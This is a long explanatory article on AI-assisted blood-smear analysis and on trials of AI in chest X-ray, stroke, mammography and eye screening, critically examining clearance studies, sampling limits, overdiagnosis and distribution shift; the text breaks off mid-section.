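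Small clots in narrow blood vessels can tear passing red cells into fragments called schistocytes, which help doctors recognise thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a clotting disorder that can kill within days without treatment. Under international guidance, laboratories should report schistocytes even when they make up less than 1% of red cells, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnostic Cytology and Genomic Testing for Hematologic Disorders*. In malaria, a technologist can see the parasites inside red cells. If platelets clump in the tube, the counter reports too few, and a doctor may treat a shortage that the patient doesn't have.

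### One slide through the machine

A technologist or a machine first spreads a drop of blood along a glass slide, thick at one end and thinning to a feathered edge. The cells sit side by side without overlapping in an area towards the thin end called the monolayer. A Romanowsky stain, a mixture of dyes, turns the nuclei purple and the material around them pink or blue. People and neural networks both rely on these colours to tell white cells apart.

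The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the next steps for SigTuple's AI100 scanner in its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The software looks for a usable part of the film and rejects the slide if it can't find one. Otherwise the scanner starts at the centre of that area and spirals outwards, refocusing and checking the picture quality at each stop. It finishes after a set count, such as 120 fields or 200 white cells.

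Software then finds the cells in each picture and separates them from the background, and a neural network proposes a type for each white cell. Most systems show the technologist the results as a gallery grouped by proposed type, such as lymphocytes or monocytes, with a separate group for unclassified cells. An odd cell often stands out, and the technologist can move it to another group, approve the rest and issue the report. The report gives the percentage of each white-cell type and notes any abnormal red cells or platelets.

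There are too many red cells for anyone to check each one. Scopio's X100 scanner collects 10,000 that don't overlap, labels them and calculates the percentage with each abnormal shape. It then applies a hand-written rule to the learned model's results, converting the percentages into grades using thresholds that the laboratory director can change. It puts a dotted line around the suggested grade, but the technologist still has to mark one.

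### Three scanner designs

CellaVision, a Swedish company, long dominated this market. Its scanners have traditionally searched the slide with a low-power lens, then taken a close-up of each white cell. Scopio instead combines many low-power pictures into one continuous, detailed image that covers about 1,000 high-power microscope fields, according to *Hematopathology Practice in the Digital Era*. The technologist can move around that image to see what lies next to a suspicious cell.

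| | CellaVision DC-1 | Scopio X100 | SigTuple AI100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the technologist sees | Close-ups of white cells, plus an overview of eight fields | One continuous image of a large area, plus single cells | Cells from fields along a spiral path |
| Magnification | 10× and 100× lenses | Software reconstructs a 100× image | One 40× lens |
| Immersion oil | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slides loaded at once | 1 | 3, or 30 in the larger X100HT | 1 |
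| Platelets | Operator estimates the number from the overview | Software suggests the number and whether there are clumps | Software suggests which types are present |

The wider view addresses what *Evaluation of Scopio Labs X100 Full Field PBS* calls the main drawback of earlier scanners. Their view was so limited that laboratories often had to put abnormal slides back under a microscope.

### The studies behind US clearance

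For its FDA clearance, SigTuple compared the AI100 with manual microscopy on 882 samples from four sites. The two methods agreed closely on the percentage of neutrophils, the most common white cells, with a correlation of 0.962 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation for monocytes was lower, at 0.789. For white cells with an abnormal appearance, the sensitivity was 95.3% and the specificity was 90.9%. These figures probably measure the combined performance of the machine and its user, since two examiners at each site evaluated the slides.

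The 95.3% sensitivity covers abnormal white cells as a group, so it doesn't show how many cases of leukaemia the device would catch. The AI100 gives blasts the same label as other "atypical cells", and the FDA lists no separate sensitivity for them. The 100% specificity for normal platelets is almost meaningless, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 34.2% to 100%, which is what a standard formula gives for two correct readings out of two.

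#### Scopio's 1,200 slides

In June 2025, the FDA cleared a version of Scopio's X100 (K243144) that adds suggestions about red cells and platelet clumps to the system's existing pre-classification of white cells. In the main study, according to the agency's summary as reproduced by Innolitics, three sites supplied 1,200 slides, each from a different blood sample. Six examiners each graded images of 200 slides without the suggestions, then graded the same images with the suggestions on screen after a three-week break.

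Positive agreement is the share of slides marked positive the first time that were positive again the second time. Negative agreement is the same measure for slides marked negative the first time. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Positive at first reading | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented red cells | 254 of 1,015 | 77.2% (71.6–82.3) | 74.5% (71.4–77.4) |
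| Teardrop-shaped red cells | 276 of 1,081 | 84.8% (80.0–88.9) | 82.2% (79.7–84.9) |
| Platelet clumps | 288 of 1,200 | 86.1% (82.1–89.9) | 87.4% (85.4–89.4) |
| Micro-organisms | 7 of 1,200 | 85.7% (50.0–100) | 99.9% (99.8–100) |
| All red-cell shapes pooled | 2,733 of 16,410 | 95.4% (94.5–96.1) | 96.4% (96.1–96.7) |

The study required at least 80% agreement, and agreement on fragmented cells was below that on both measures. The study still passed because it applied the requirement to whole categories and grouped fragmented cells with 13 other shape features. Fragmented cells made up only 6% of the judgements in that category but 41% of the disagreements.

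The suggestions also seem to have changed what the examiners reported. They marked fragmented cells on 254 slides without the suggestions and on 390 with them. The result changed from negative to positive on 194 slides and from positive to negative on 58. Ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same slide should move roughly as many slides in each direction. The software may have helped the examiners notice real fragments or led them to report fragments that weren't there. The study can't show which happened, because it had no independent check on which reading was right.

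A supplementary study partly provided one. Two experienced operators read 75 slides both with the Scopio system and under an ordinary microscope, with a break in between. The system's result was positive for 29 of the 35 slides that were positive under the microscope, or 82.9% (73.3–90.7), and negative for 33 of the other 40, or 82.5% (69.6–94.4). At the lower end of the first interval, the system would miss more than a quarter of positive slides.

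Nearly half of the 75 slides were positive, far more than a laboratory would normally see. If the microscope readings were always correct and one smear in 20 contained fragments, the same error rates would mean that only about 20% of the system's positive results were correct.

In a separate test, Scopio's software scanned 27 samples repeatedly, 2,160 scans in all, and its suggestions for fragmented cells matched the reference grade 99% of the time. Because these were repeated scans of a few selected slides, the result mainly shows that the software is consistent. It is weak evidence of how well the software will do on a new patient.

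Scopio states in a summary accompanying the clearance letter from the FDA (2025) that a software failure would not create a probable risk of death or serious injury. This claim seems too confident for a tool that looks for signs of a clotting emergency. The technologist makes the final decision, but trusting a wrong suggestion could still delay treatment.

#### Why agreement is not accuracy

All of these studies measure the machine's performance by its agreement with people, who themselves disagree when identifying blood cells. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnostic Cytology and Genomic Testing for Hematologic Disorders* notes that schistocytes have no standard definition based on shape and that technologists vary widely in identifying them.

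Suppose the machine and the microscopist are each right on 90% of slides and make their mistakes independently. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

That is very close to the overall agreement of 82.7% in the study of 75 slides. The same figure could come from a perfect microscopist and a machine that is right 83% of the time, or the reverse. If the microscopist and the machine make the same mistakes, they could agree on every slide and still be wrong on 10% of them. Shared mistakes are a particular worry in the larger Scopio study, which compared each examiner's reading with his or her own earlier reading of the same image.

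A better test would use evidence that doesn't depend on a cell's appearance. For blasts, laboratories can use flow cytometry, which identifies cells by the proteins they carry. For schistocytes, researchers could check whether the patient turned out to have the clotting disorder.

### How many blasts the machines find

In *The Diagnostic Performance of the Cellavision DC-1 Digital Morphology Analyser*, Kowald, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested CellaVision's small scanner on 88 smears from patients with leukaemia. Two laboratory medicine students checked the machine's label for each cell. They identified 3,200 blasts. The machine had labelled 1,375 of these as blasts, a sensitivity of 43%, and another 1,142 as lymphocytes, which are normal white cells.

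The published paper gives the sensitivity as 86.4%, but this is the positive predictive value, because it divides the 1,375 correctly identified blasts by the 1,591 cells that the machine called blasts. The value is high partly because about 41% of all the cells in these smears were blasts.

The 43% may be a little too low. On average, the students' blast percentages were 5.7 points higher than those of an experienced scientist who had read the slides under a microscope, so the students probably labelled some other cells as blasts. But the machine's percentages were 11.3 points lower than the scientist's, so it clearly missed many blasts whether it is compared with the students or the scientist.

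An older study sounds much more favourable. In *Performance evaluation and relevance of the CellaVision™ DM96 system in routine analysis*, Cornet, Perol and Troussard (2008) reported on 440 patients with abnormal counter results and found that an earlier CellaVision model detected blasts in every patient who had them. One of the three worked for Sysmex, the maker of the counter. Both results can be true, because a machine can mislabel most of a patient's blasts and still flag the patient if it labels one correctly. With 80 blasts in a count of 200, a machine with a sensitivity of 43% would label about 34 correctly. With only two blasts, it would mislabel both about a third of the time (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

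An international review advised laboratories to consider going back to the microscope whenever they suspect blasts on a CellaVision system. A published comment, *Digital morphology analyzers in hematology*, objected that this advice contradicts studies the review cites. The results from Kowald and colleagues support the review's caution, at least for the DC-1 and for patients with few blasts.

### Cells that nobody counted

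Even a perfect classifier can't label a cell that isn't in the sample it receives. If a share p of a patient's white cells is abnormal, and the machine picks n cells at random, then:

Chance of picking no abnormal cells = (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1% abnormal cells and a count of 200, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 0.5% it is about 37%.

| Abnormal share of white cells | Count of 100 | Count of 200 | Count of 500 |
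|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 1.8% | less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 37% | 8% |

The DC-1 and AI100 usually count 100 cells. If 0.5% of cells are abnormal, a laboratory would need to count about 600 to have a 95% chance of including at least one abnormal cell.

Classifier errors make it more likely that rare blasts will be missed. If a classifier recognises only 43% of blasts, there is a 42% chance that it will correctly label none in a 200-cell count from a patient with 1% blasts, compared with 13% for a perfect classifier. The technologist may still spot a mislabelled blast among the lymphocytes.

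Wang and colleagues saw the effect of sample size in real patients. CellaVision's DI-60 found blasts in 8 of the 17 patients who had them. A Chinese scanner called Cygnus found them in 9 patients when it was set to count 200 cells, and in all 17 when it scanned the whole slide. Cygnus used the same kind of recognition software both times, so it probably missed most of the others in the shorter scan because it examined too few cells. The DI-60 often couldn't reach 200 cells because these patients had so few white cells.

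The cells weren't spread at random either. About 68% of the blasts lay in the thicker part of the film, outside the region that scanners usually examine, so the formula could overstate how reliable a standard count is.

The whole-slide scan result needs some caution because Wang and colleagues list the maker of Cygnus among their affiliations and the result rests on only 17 patients. A scanner that found 84% of such patients would still find all 17 about 5% of the time. The experts also relied partly on the scanners' findings, so they might not have counted a blast that every scan missed. But the main finding fits the arithmetic, and a whole-slide scan took about 10 minutes, compared with 40 for a person at a microscope.

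### From blood to bone marrow

If a smear suggests leukaemia, a doctor will often use a needle to take a sample of liquid bone marrow, called an aspirate. Marrow is harder to read than blood because it normally contains cells at every stage of development. The percentage of blasts also directly affects the diagnosis. At 20% a patient may have acute myeloid leukaemia, while 5% is an important dividing line among related disorders.

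Scopio's marrow software received European approval in late 2022, according to Fierce Biotech, and in March 2024 it became the first product of its kind that the FDA authorised. Innolitics' *X100 with Full Field Bone Marrow Aspirate (BMA) Application* (2024) describes the supporting study. At three sites, operators reviewed 615 slides with the software and later under a microscope. Sensitivity was 93.3% and specificity 87.4% for detecting whether blasts had reached 5%, and 91.7% and 96.3% for the 20% threshold. Operators could correct the software's results before the study recorded them, so these figures reflect the combined performance of operators and software.

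A result near a diagnostic cutoff can change from one scan to the next. When Scopio scanned one slide 80 times, the results averaged 18.0% blasts, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the results were normally distributed, about 9% of scans would put that slide above 20%. Manual counts vary too, so a doctor shouldn't base a diagnosis on a difference of one or two points with either method.

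Zini, Marra and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the Performance of Siemens Scopio Digital Morphology*, tested the system on 350 routine marrow samples from a hospital in Rome. Before experts corrected the machine's labels, its percentages had a correlation of 0.91 with the microscope's on samples with less than 5% blasts, but only 0.59 on samples above 5%. The corrections raised the second figure to 0.84. Even a high correlation doesn't show that the percentages match, since a machine that always reported half the true percentage would have a correlation of 1.

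The system did best on nearly normal marrow and worst where leukaemia was most likely. It could still be useful, because many marrow samples come from follow-up visits, when doctors hope to find few blasts. It also outdid the microscopists at finding megakaryocytes, the large cells that make platelets. In 32 samples where they had reported none, it found between one and seven.

### Stains, scanners and bad smears

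Poor slides cause some obvious failures. Kowald and colleagues began with 98 smears and dropped 10, mostly because the scanner couldn't finish processing them. Its error messages listed films that were too short or uneven, stains that were too light or dark, and badly spread white cells. In Rome, 16 of the 350 samples were so crowded that the system gave no usable count, and the images of 13 more were too poor for experts to correct the labels.

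These failures are safer than a wrong label because the technologist knows to use a microscope. But they make published accuracy look better than it would be across all patients. The 29 samples in Rome came from people with leukaemia or related cancers, whose blood and marrow are often packed with abnormal cells, so the disease itself can make the slide unreadable.

Changes in staining can be hard to notice. Laboratories use different dye recipes and timings, and an old batch of dye may make every nucleus slightly paler. A person soon adjusts, but a network trained on darker nuclei may treat the paler colour as a feature of the cell and label it differently, which would be a case of distribution shift.

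Scanners can have a similar effect even when the stain stays the same. Scopio ran the same nine marrow slides on four of its own instruments at three sites. One slide averaged 2.7% plasma cells, a kind of white cell that multiplies in the cancer myeloma. Repeated scans on the same instrument had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the variation between instruments and sites was 2.0 points. No operator had changed the labels and the slide was the same, so the difference must have come from the equipment or how each site used it. The difference wouldn't often have mattered for this patient, since the usual threshold for myeloma is 10%. But all four instruments had the same design, and another manufacturer's camera would probably change the image more.

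Daily checks catch only some of these problems. Users of Scopio's blood-smear system scan a standard slide and confirm that the system has correctly identified and located at least 95% of the white cells. This should reveal a dirty lens or a failing lamp, but not a patient's slide stained badly an hour later. It also doesn't test whether the system can tell a blast from a lymphocyte.

The software struggles with rare cells even on a perfect slide, because developers have fewer examples to train it on. In Rome, the system put many lymphoma cells in the "unclassified" group, which at least alerts the technologist. Zini and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too few of these cells. Errors with promyelocytes, which are slightly more mature than blasts, are more worrying, because large numbers of abnormal ones point to acute promyelocytic leukaemia, which needs urgent treatment.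 The DC-1 correctly labelled only 15 of the 98 promyelocytes that Kowald and colleagues' students identified. In Rome, the software scattered the abnormal ones across several categories, though experts could still recognise the disease on screen.

There is even less evidence on malaria. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnostic Cytology and Genomic Testing for Hematologic Disorders* lists malaria parasites among the things CellaVision cannot identify. Scopio does offer a suggestion for micro-organisms, but only seven of the 1,200 slides in the Scopio study were positive at the first reading, too few to show how reliably the system would find the parasites.

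### CytoDiffusion and unusual cells

An ordinary classifier has to divide its score among a fixed set of labels. If an image shows a kind of cell that was missing from the training data, the classifier may still give one of those labels a high score. Developers can add an "unclassified" group for images with low scores, but that doesn't catch wrong labels with high scores.

CytoDiffusion, a research system from three British universities, uses the same kind of AI as image generators, according to the University of Cambridge. The results appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. This kind of AI, called a diffusion model, learns from pictures to which the training program has added random speckle. The model has to work out what speckle was added, and to do this well it has to learn what real cells look like.

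A diffusion model can also classify cells. The software adds speckle to a new picture, then runs the model several times to remove it, each time with a different cell type as the label. If the model removes the speckle best with the label "monocyte", the cell is probably a monocyte. If it does badly with every label, the cell may be unlike any in the model's training data, and the software can send the picture to a specialist.

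Freeman (2025) reports in *Generative AI model detects blood cell abnormalities* that CytoDiffusion described cells more accurately and reliably than human experts. In a test on abnormal cells, it had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.96, according to a summary in The Pathologist labelled as AI-generated. If 2 of 200 white cells from a patient were abnormal, a system with those rates would flag about 10 cells, of which about 8 would be false alarms. A specialist could check 10 cells much more easily than 200, so the system could be useful even with a low predictive value.

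The developers also wanted the system to cope with changed equipment and to indicate when it was unsure. The Pathologist's *Smarter Digital Morphology Triage* (2026) says the design aimed to handle shifts between data sources and variable slides, and the AI-generated summary reports that the system dealt with uncertainty better than conventional models. To help a laboratory technologist choose which cells to check, the system should report higher uncertainty on the images it gets wrong, including those from a scanner it wasn't trained on.

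CytoDiffusion is slow, taking about 1.8 seconds per image. Counting 200 cells would take 6 minutes, and counting the 600 needed to reliably find a 0.5% abnormality would take 18 minutes. More computing power could shorten this, but the model still couldn't flag a cell that the scanner didn't photograph.

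## What have trials shown about AI in other medical images?

Studies of blood-cell software mostly measure how closely its results match people's. For breast X-rays, chest X-rays and photographs of the eye, researchers have also run randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients' care involves the AI. A few of these trials followed patients long enough to see whether the AI changed their treatment or their health.

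The results depend heavily on the job that the clinic gives the software.

| Role | What the software does | Who still reads the image |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the queue | Moves suspicious images to the front | A person reads every image, some sooner than others |
| Marking suspicious spots | Highlights places to look at | A person reads every image, with the marks |
| Replacing one of two readers | Gives one of the two opinions | One person, and usually others if the two opinions differ |
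| Deciding alone | Issues the result | Nobody, unless the software refers the patient |

A test on stored images shows whether the software's output matches diagnoses that doctors have already made, but not how a radiologist would have used that output. A trial can show that a clinic finds more disease when its staff use the software, but finding a disease early helps patients only if the disease would have harmed them and earlier treatment works better.

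### Sorting the queue

In England, a suspicious chest X-ray should lead to a CT scan, a more detailed three-dimensional X-ray, within 72 hours. Using AI to move suspicious X-rays up the queue might help hospitals meet that target. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this on 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, the software alerted staff to suspicious images so they could report those first. On other days it sent no alerts, but staff still saw its marks when they reached each image, so the trial measured only the effect of changing the order.

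| Median time from the X-ray | With sorting | Without sorting |
|---|---|---|
| To the written report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, counting only scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

AI sorting significantly sped up only the X-ray reports. It saved about 13 hours in a process that takes weeks, and hospitals had little spare capacity to use the time. Only 172 patients had a CT scan on the same day as their X-ray.

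In an earlier trial, described in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), trained radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and also sent suspicious cases for a same-day CT scan. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, without AI sorting the queue. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it suggests that delays after the X-ray is reported matter more than the wait for the report.

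The researchers call their result conclusive in the 2026 paper, which is a little strong. They planned the trial to detect a 10-day cut in time to diagnosis from 63 days, or about 16%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so it doesn't quite rule out a cut of that size. Slightly more patients had a CT scan within 14 days when the software sorted the queue (about 3.4%, against 3.0%), a difference that isn't visible in the identical medians. Even if sorting caused that difference, it didn't clearly shorten the time to diagnosis or treatment.

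The software also raised many false alarms. Expert reviewers examined most of the X-rays on which the software and the human report disagreed about at least one finding. In that group, the software had flagged 19,215 images for an opacity, a pale patch that can be a sign of cancer or infection, and 11,284 of those flags were wrong. Staff said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. But 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer had an X-ray that the software marked as abnormal and human readers reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found the X-ray abnormal. The researchers knew of only a few definite human errors among these cases, so it is unclear how many of the patients could have been diagnosed earlier.

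The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* announces plans to offer such tools to every hospital group in the National Health Service (NHS). It quotes the head of a lung cancer charity as saying that the technology is already speeding up both X-ray reporting and diagnosis. The trial supports only the claim about reporting, at least when the software is used to sort the queue. A second study, described in the University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study*, has evaluated 87,000 chest X-rays in nine hospitals, and its final report should show whether the result holds in another health service.

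### Brain scans and stroke

Sorting scans may help more when a treatment team is already waiting. In many severe strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and doctors try to pull it out quickly through a tube. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced software at four American stroke centres that detected these blockages on scans and sent alerts to the treatment team's phones. Treatment began about 11 minutes sooner after patients arrived. This matters because brain tissue dies with each minute of delay, but the trial was too small to establish whether patients recovered better.

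A much larger Chinese trial, with 21,603 patients at 77 hospitals, did measure patients' health (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026, *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*). The trial randomly assigned some of the hospitals a system that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. Within three months, 2.9% of patients at those hospitals had another stroke, had a heart attack or died from vascular disease, compared with 3.9% at the other hospitals. That is about one fewer event for every 95 patients. The difference remained after a year.

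Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly. This may be because the system mainly helped doctors prevent the next stroke, whereas much of a patient's disability comes from the first one. The hospitals got the scan analysis and the treatment advice together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from reading the images. The improvement in measured care was also small, from 89.8% to 91.4% of recommended steps, so a 26% reduction in events is a little surprising. Staff knew which hospitals had the system, and BMJ Group lists a technology company among the trial's funders. The result is encouraging for the whole package but is weak evidence for image reading alone.

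### The MASAI trial of breast screening

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, reports that the strongest evidence for AI that flags findings comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and radiologists are scarce in many countries.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the AI group's procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first read the image without the software's marks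 on suspicious spots, then switched the marks on.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, later reported the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. Some were visible on the earlier image but missed, while others grew quickly afterwards.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
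|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back but had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the published rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the software did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Their judgment was essential to preventing a larger increase. The software marked about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to call those women back unless the finding was obviously false, but they called back only 39%.

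The result for interval cancers is more modest. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers set out to show that the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers, and they narrowly succeeded. The trial is good evidence that similar clinics can almost halve their radiologists' reading without missing many more cancers, but it doesn't establish that the AI prevents interval cancers. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is promising, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions.

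The trial took place in one region of Sweden with one brand of software and one make of mammography machine. Nearly all the radiologists had more than five years of screening experience. Less experienced staff might dismiss fewer false alarms or rely more on a low score.

### Cancers that would never have done harm

Some cancers grow so slowly that a woman would die of something else without ever noticing them. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. She may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry with no benefit, and neither she nor her doctor can tell that her cancer was harmless. A false alarm is different because further tests show there is no cancer.

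The MASAI figures show why finding more cancers isn't the same as providing more benefit. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have appeared within two years. Many were probably found early and would have turned up at the next screening or later. Others might never have caused symptoms. If clinics screen both groups in the same way from now on, the standard group's total should catch up to the extent that the extra cancers were just found early. A gap lasting many years would point to overdiagnosis.

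Sensitivity can't show whether finding more cancers helped patients, because the trial calculated it as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. If all 76 extra cancers were harmless and the number of interval cancers stayed at 93, sensitivity would still rise from 73.8% to 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%, even though nobody had benefited.

The extra cancers found with AI were probably a mixture of ones that would have caused harm and ones that wouldn't, but the trial doesn't show in what proportions. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers (abnormal cells still confined to where they started, usually a milk duct) with AI, compared with 45 without it. About half of the increase was high-grade and likely to become invasive. Doctors worry about overdiagnosis most with low-grade in situ cancers, which grow slowest, and the most common type of these didn't increase.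 Among the invasive cancers, which have begun to spread into nearby tissue, 33 of the 53 extra ones were grade I, which usually grows most slowly. But the AI group also had 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with 6 in the group without AI.

Even without AI, researchers disagree about how common overdiagnosis is. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* describes an English study of more than 57,000 women with breast cancer and gives several reasons why estimates differ, including whether researchers count in situ cancers and how long they follow women after screening stops. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would be the most direct test of benefit, but large cancer screening trials can take decades, as Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024) note in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*.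 Clinics would be using different software by then.

### Replacing a radiologist

In MASAI, a radiologist who could see the AI's score read every mammogram, but most mammograms did not get a second reading. Software can replace the second radiologist more directly by reading the images independently, though most of the evidence for this comes from stored images.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 NHS mammograms. The software detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are lower than MASAI's, partly because the study followed women for 39 months and so counted cancers that may not have been visible on the original image. The software's specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2% for the reader, which means about 9 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer.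 The study counted this as "noninferior" because it allowed a 5% margin, which would also have accepted a specificity of about 90%, or roughly twice as many false alarms as the human reader.

The researchers then ran the software at 12 screening sites without letting it influence anyone's care. It worked technically, but the new images differed from the earlier ones (distribution shift), so the team had to reset the threshold. Good results on stored images did not carry over directly to live use, even in the same health service.

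Stored images also leave out the discussion that follows when two readers disagree. Other radiologists usually make the final decision, a step called arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* included this step in a study of 50,000 women, with 22 readers settling 8,732 cases. One radiologist with the software did no worse than two radiologists, within the study's 5% margin. The arbitrators rejected many of the software's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers appeared later, so some of the extra accuracy was lost. An unexplained mark on an image is easy to mistake for another false alarm, so the arbitrators weren't necessarily careless.

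Figures from routine screening are mostly favourable but less reliable than those from randomised trials. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and about the same number of women were called back in both groups. Because women were not randomly assigned, some of these differences may come from changes in staff, equipment or the women screened.

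A Spanish programme, however, called back 13% more women with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares six such studies and concludes that the effect on call-backs seems to depend on the threshold and on how clinics settle disagreements, rather than on the algorithm. Clinics also partly choose how much of radiologists' time they save, since they can always save more by sending fewer images to a second reader.

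#### Could the software read mammograms alone?

In a Swedish study of 55,581 women, AI software alone performed about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists also read every mammogram, and that radiologists discussed any case flagged by the software or by either reader. The result for the software alone is a calculation of what would have happened if the radiologists' own readings hadn't counted.

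*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled 100,000 British women and found that replacing both readers with AI was very likely the most cost-effective option. That result depends on the model's accuracy figures, and the paper warns that the gains could be smaller in everyday practice. In MASAI, human readers dismissed most of the software's strongest alarms, and a hospital that replaced both readers would lose that check.

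### Eye screening without a clinician

Software can already screen patients for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading the images. In this disease, diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. People often notice nothing until they have lost some sight, so doctors recommend regular checks, but many patients never go. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system of this kind. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either seeing a specialist or having another check in 12 months.

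The trial behind that decision took place in ordinary primary care offices, so it provides stronger evidence than a test on stored images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 sites and compared the software's results with diagnoses from an expert reading centre that used more detailed imaging. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The software produced a result for 96% of participants whose eyes the experts could assess. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but the researchers set their targets in advance and the reading centre was independent.

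About a quarter of the participants in the analysis had disease serious enough to refer. In an ordinary clinic the share may be far lower. Kanagasingam and colleagues (2018) tried a different system on 193 patients at an Australian primary care practice. It flagged 17 people, but only 2 of them (12%) had disease that needed referral. Its specificity was about 92%, slightly better than in the IDx-DR trial, but the disease was so rare at the practice that most of the alarms were false. Two cases are also far too few to show how often the system would miss disease that needs referral.

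Taking good enough pictures can be harder than reading them. Beede and colleagues (2020), mostly researchers at Google, watched nurses in 11 Thai clinics use the company's software for reading eye photographs. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the rooms weren't dark enough. Some patients had to travel to a specialist as a result, even though a person might have been able to read their photographs.

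Performance also varies widely between products. Lee and colleagues (2021) tested seven eye-screening systems on stored images from 23,724 American veterans. The weakest system missed almost half the cases (51% sensitivity), and the strongest missed about one in seven (86%). One product's success in its approval trial is therefore little guide to how another will perform.

The main benefit of these systems may be that more people get checked. In an American trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye examination during their clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group within six months. If 100 people had diabetic eye disease, an examination with a sensitivity of 87% would detect 87 of them if all were examined, while a perfect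 specialist who saw only 22 would detect 22.

A referral helps only if the patient gets treatment. Of the 25 young people whose AI result was abnormal, 16 saw a specialist, a much higher rate than in the other group. The trial was too short to show whether this saved anyone's sight.

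## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in use?

Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training. Those examples come from the same hospitals, cameras or battlefields as the training data, so a good score shows only that the model works on more data of the same kind. In use, the data may be different, several sensors may fail together, or an opponent may try to fool the system. The system's own alerts can also change what its sensors record.

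### New images and new patients

Distribution shift takes two basic forms, which affect error rates differently. The inputs may look different, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner. Or the disease may become more or less common, while sick patients and healthy patients each look the same as before.

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) uses an algorithm with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity to illustrate a change in how common a disease is. The first two rows below use the paper's two disease rates, and the third adds a clinic where the disease is rare. Each row assumes 1,000 patients.

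| Share with the disease | Cases missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | "Clear" results that are right | All results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 82% | 89% | 85% |
| 90% | 90 | 20 | 98% | 47% | 89% |
| 5% | 5 | 190 | 19% | 99% | 80.5% |

The algorithm is the same in every row. Its overall accuracy is highest in the second row, even though more than half of the patients it clears in that row are sick.

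The model's scores also stop being true probabilities. If sick and healthy patients look the same as before, a simple formula corrects them:

New odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new clinic ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

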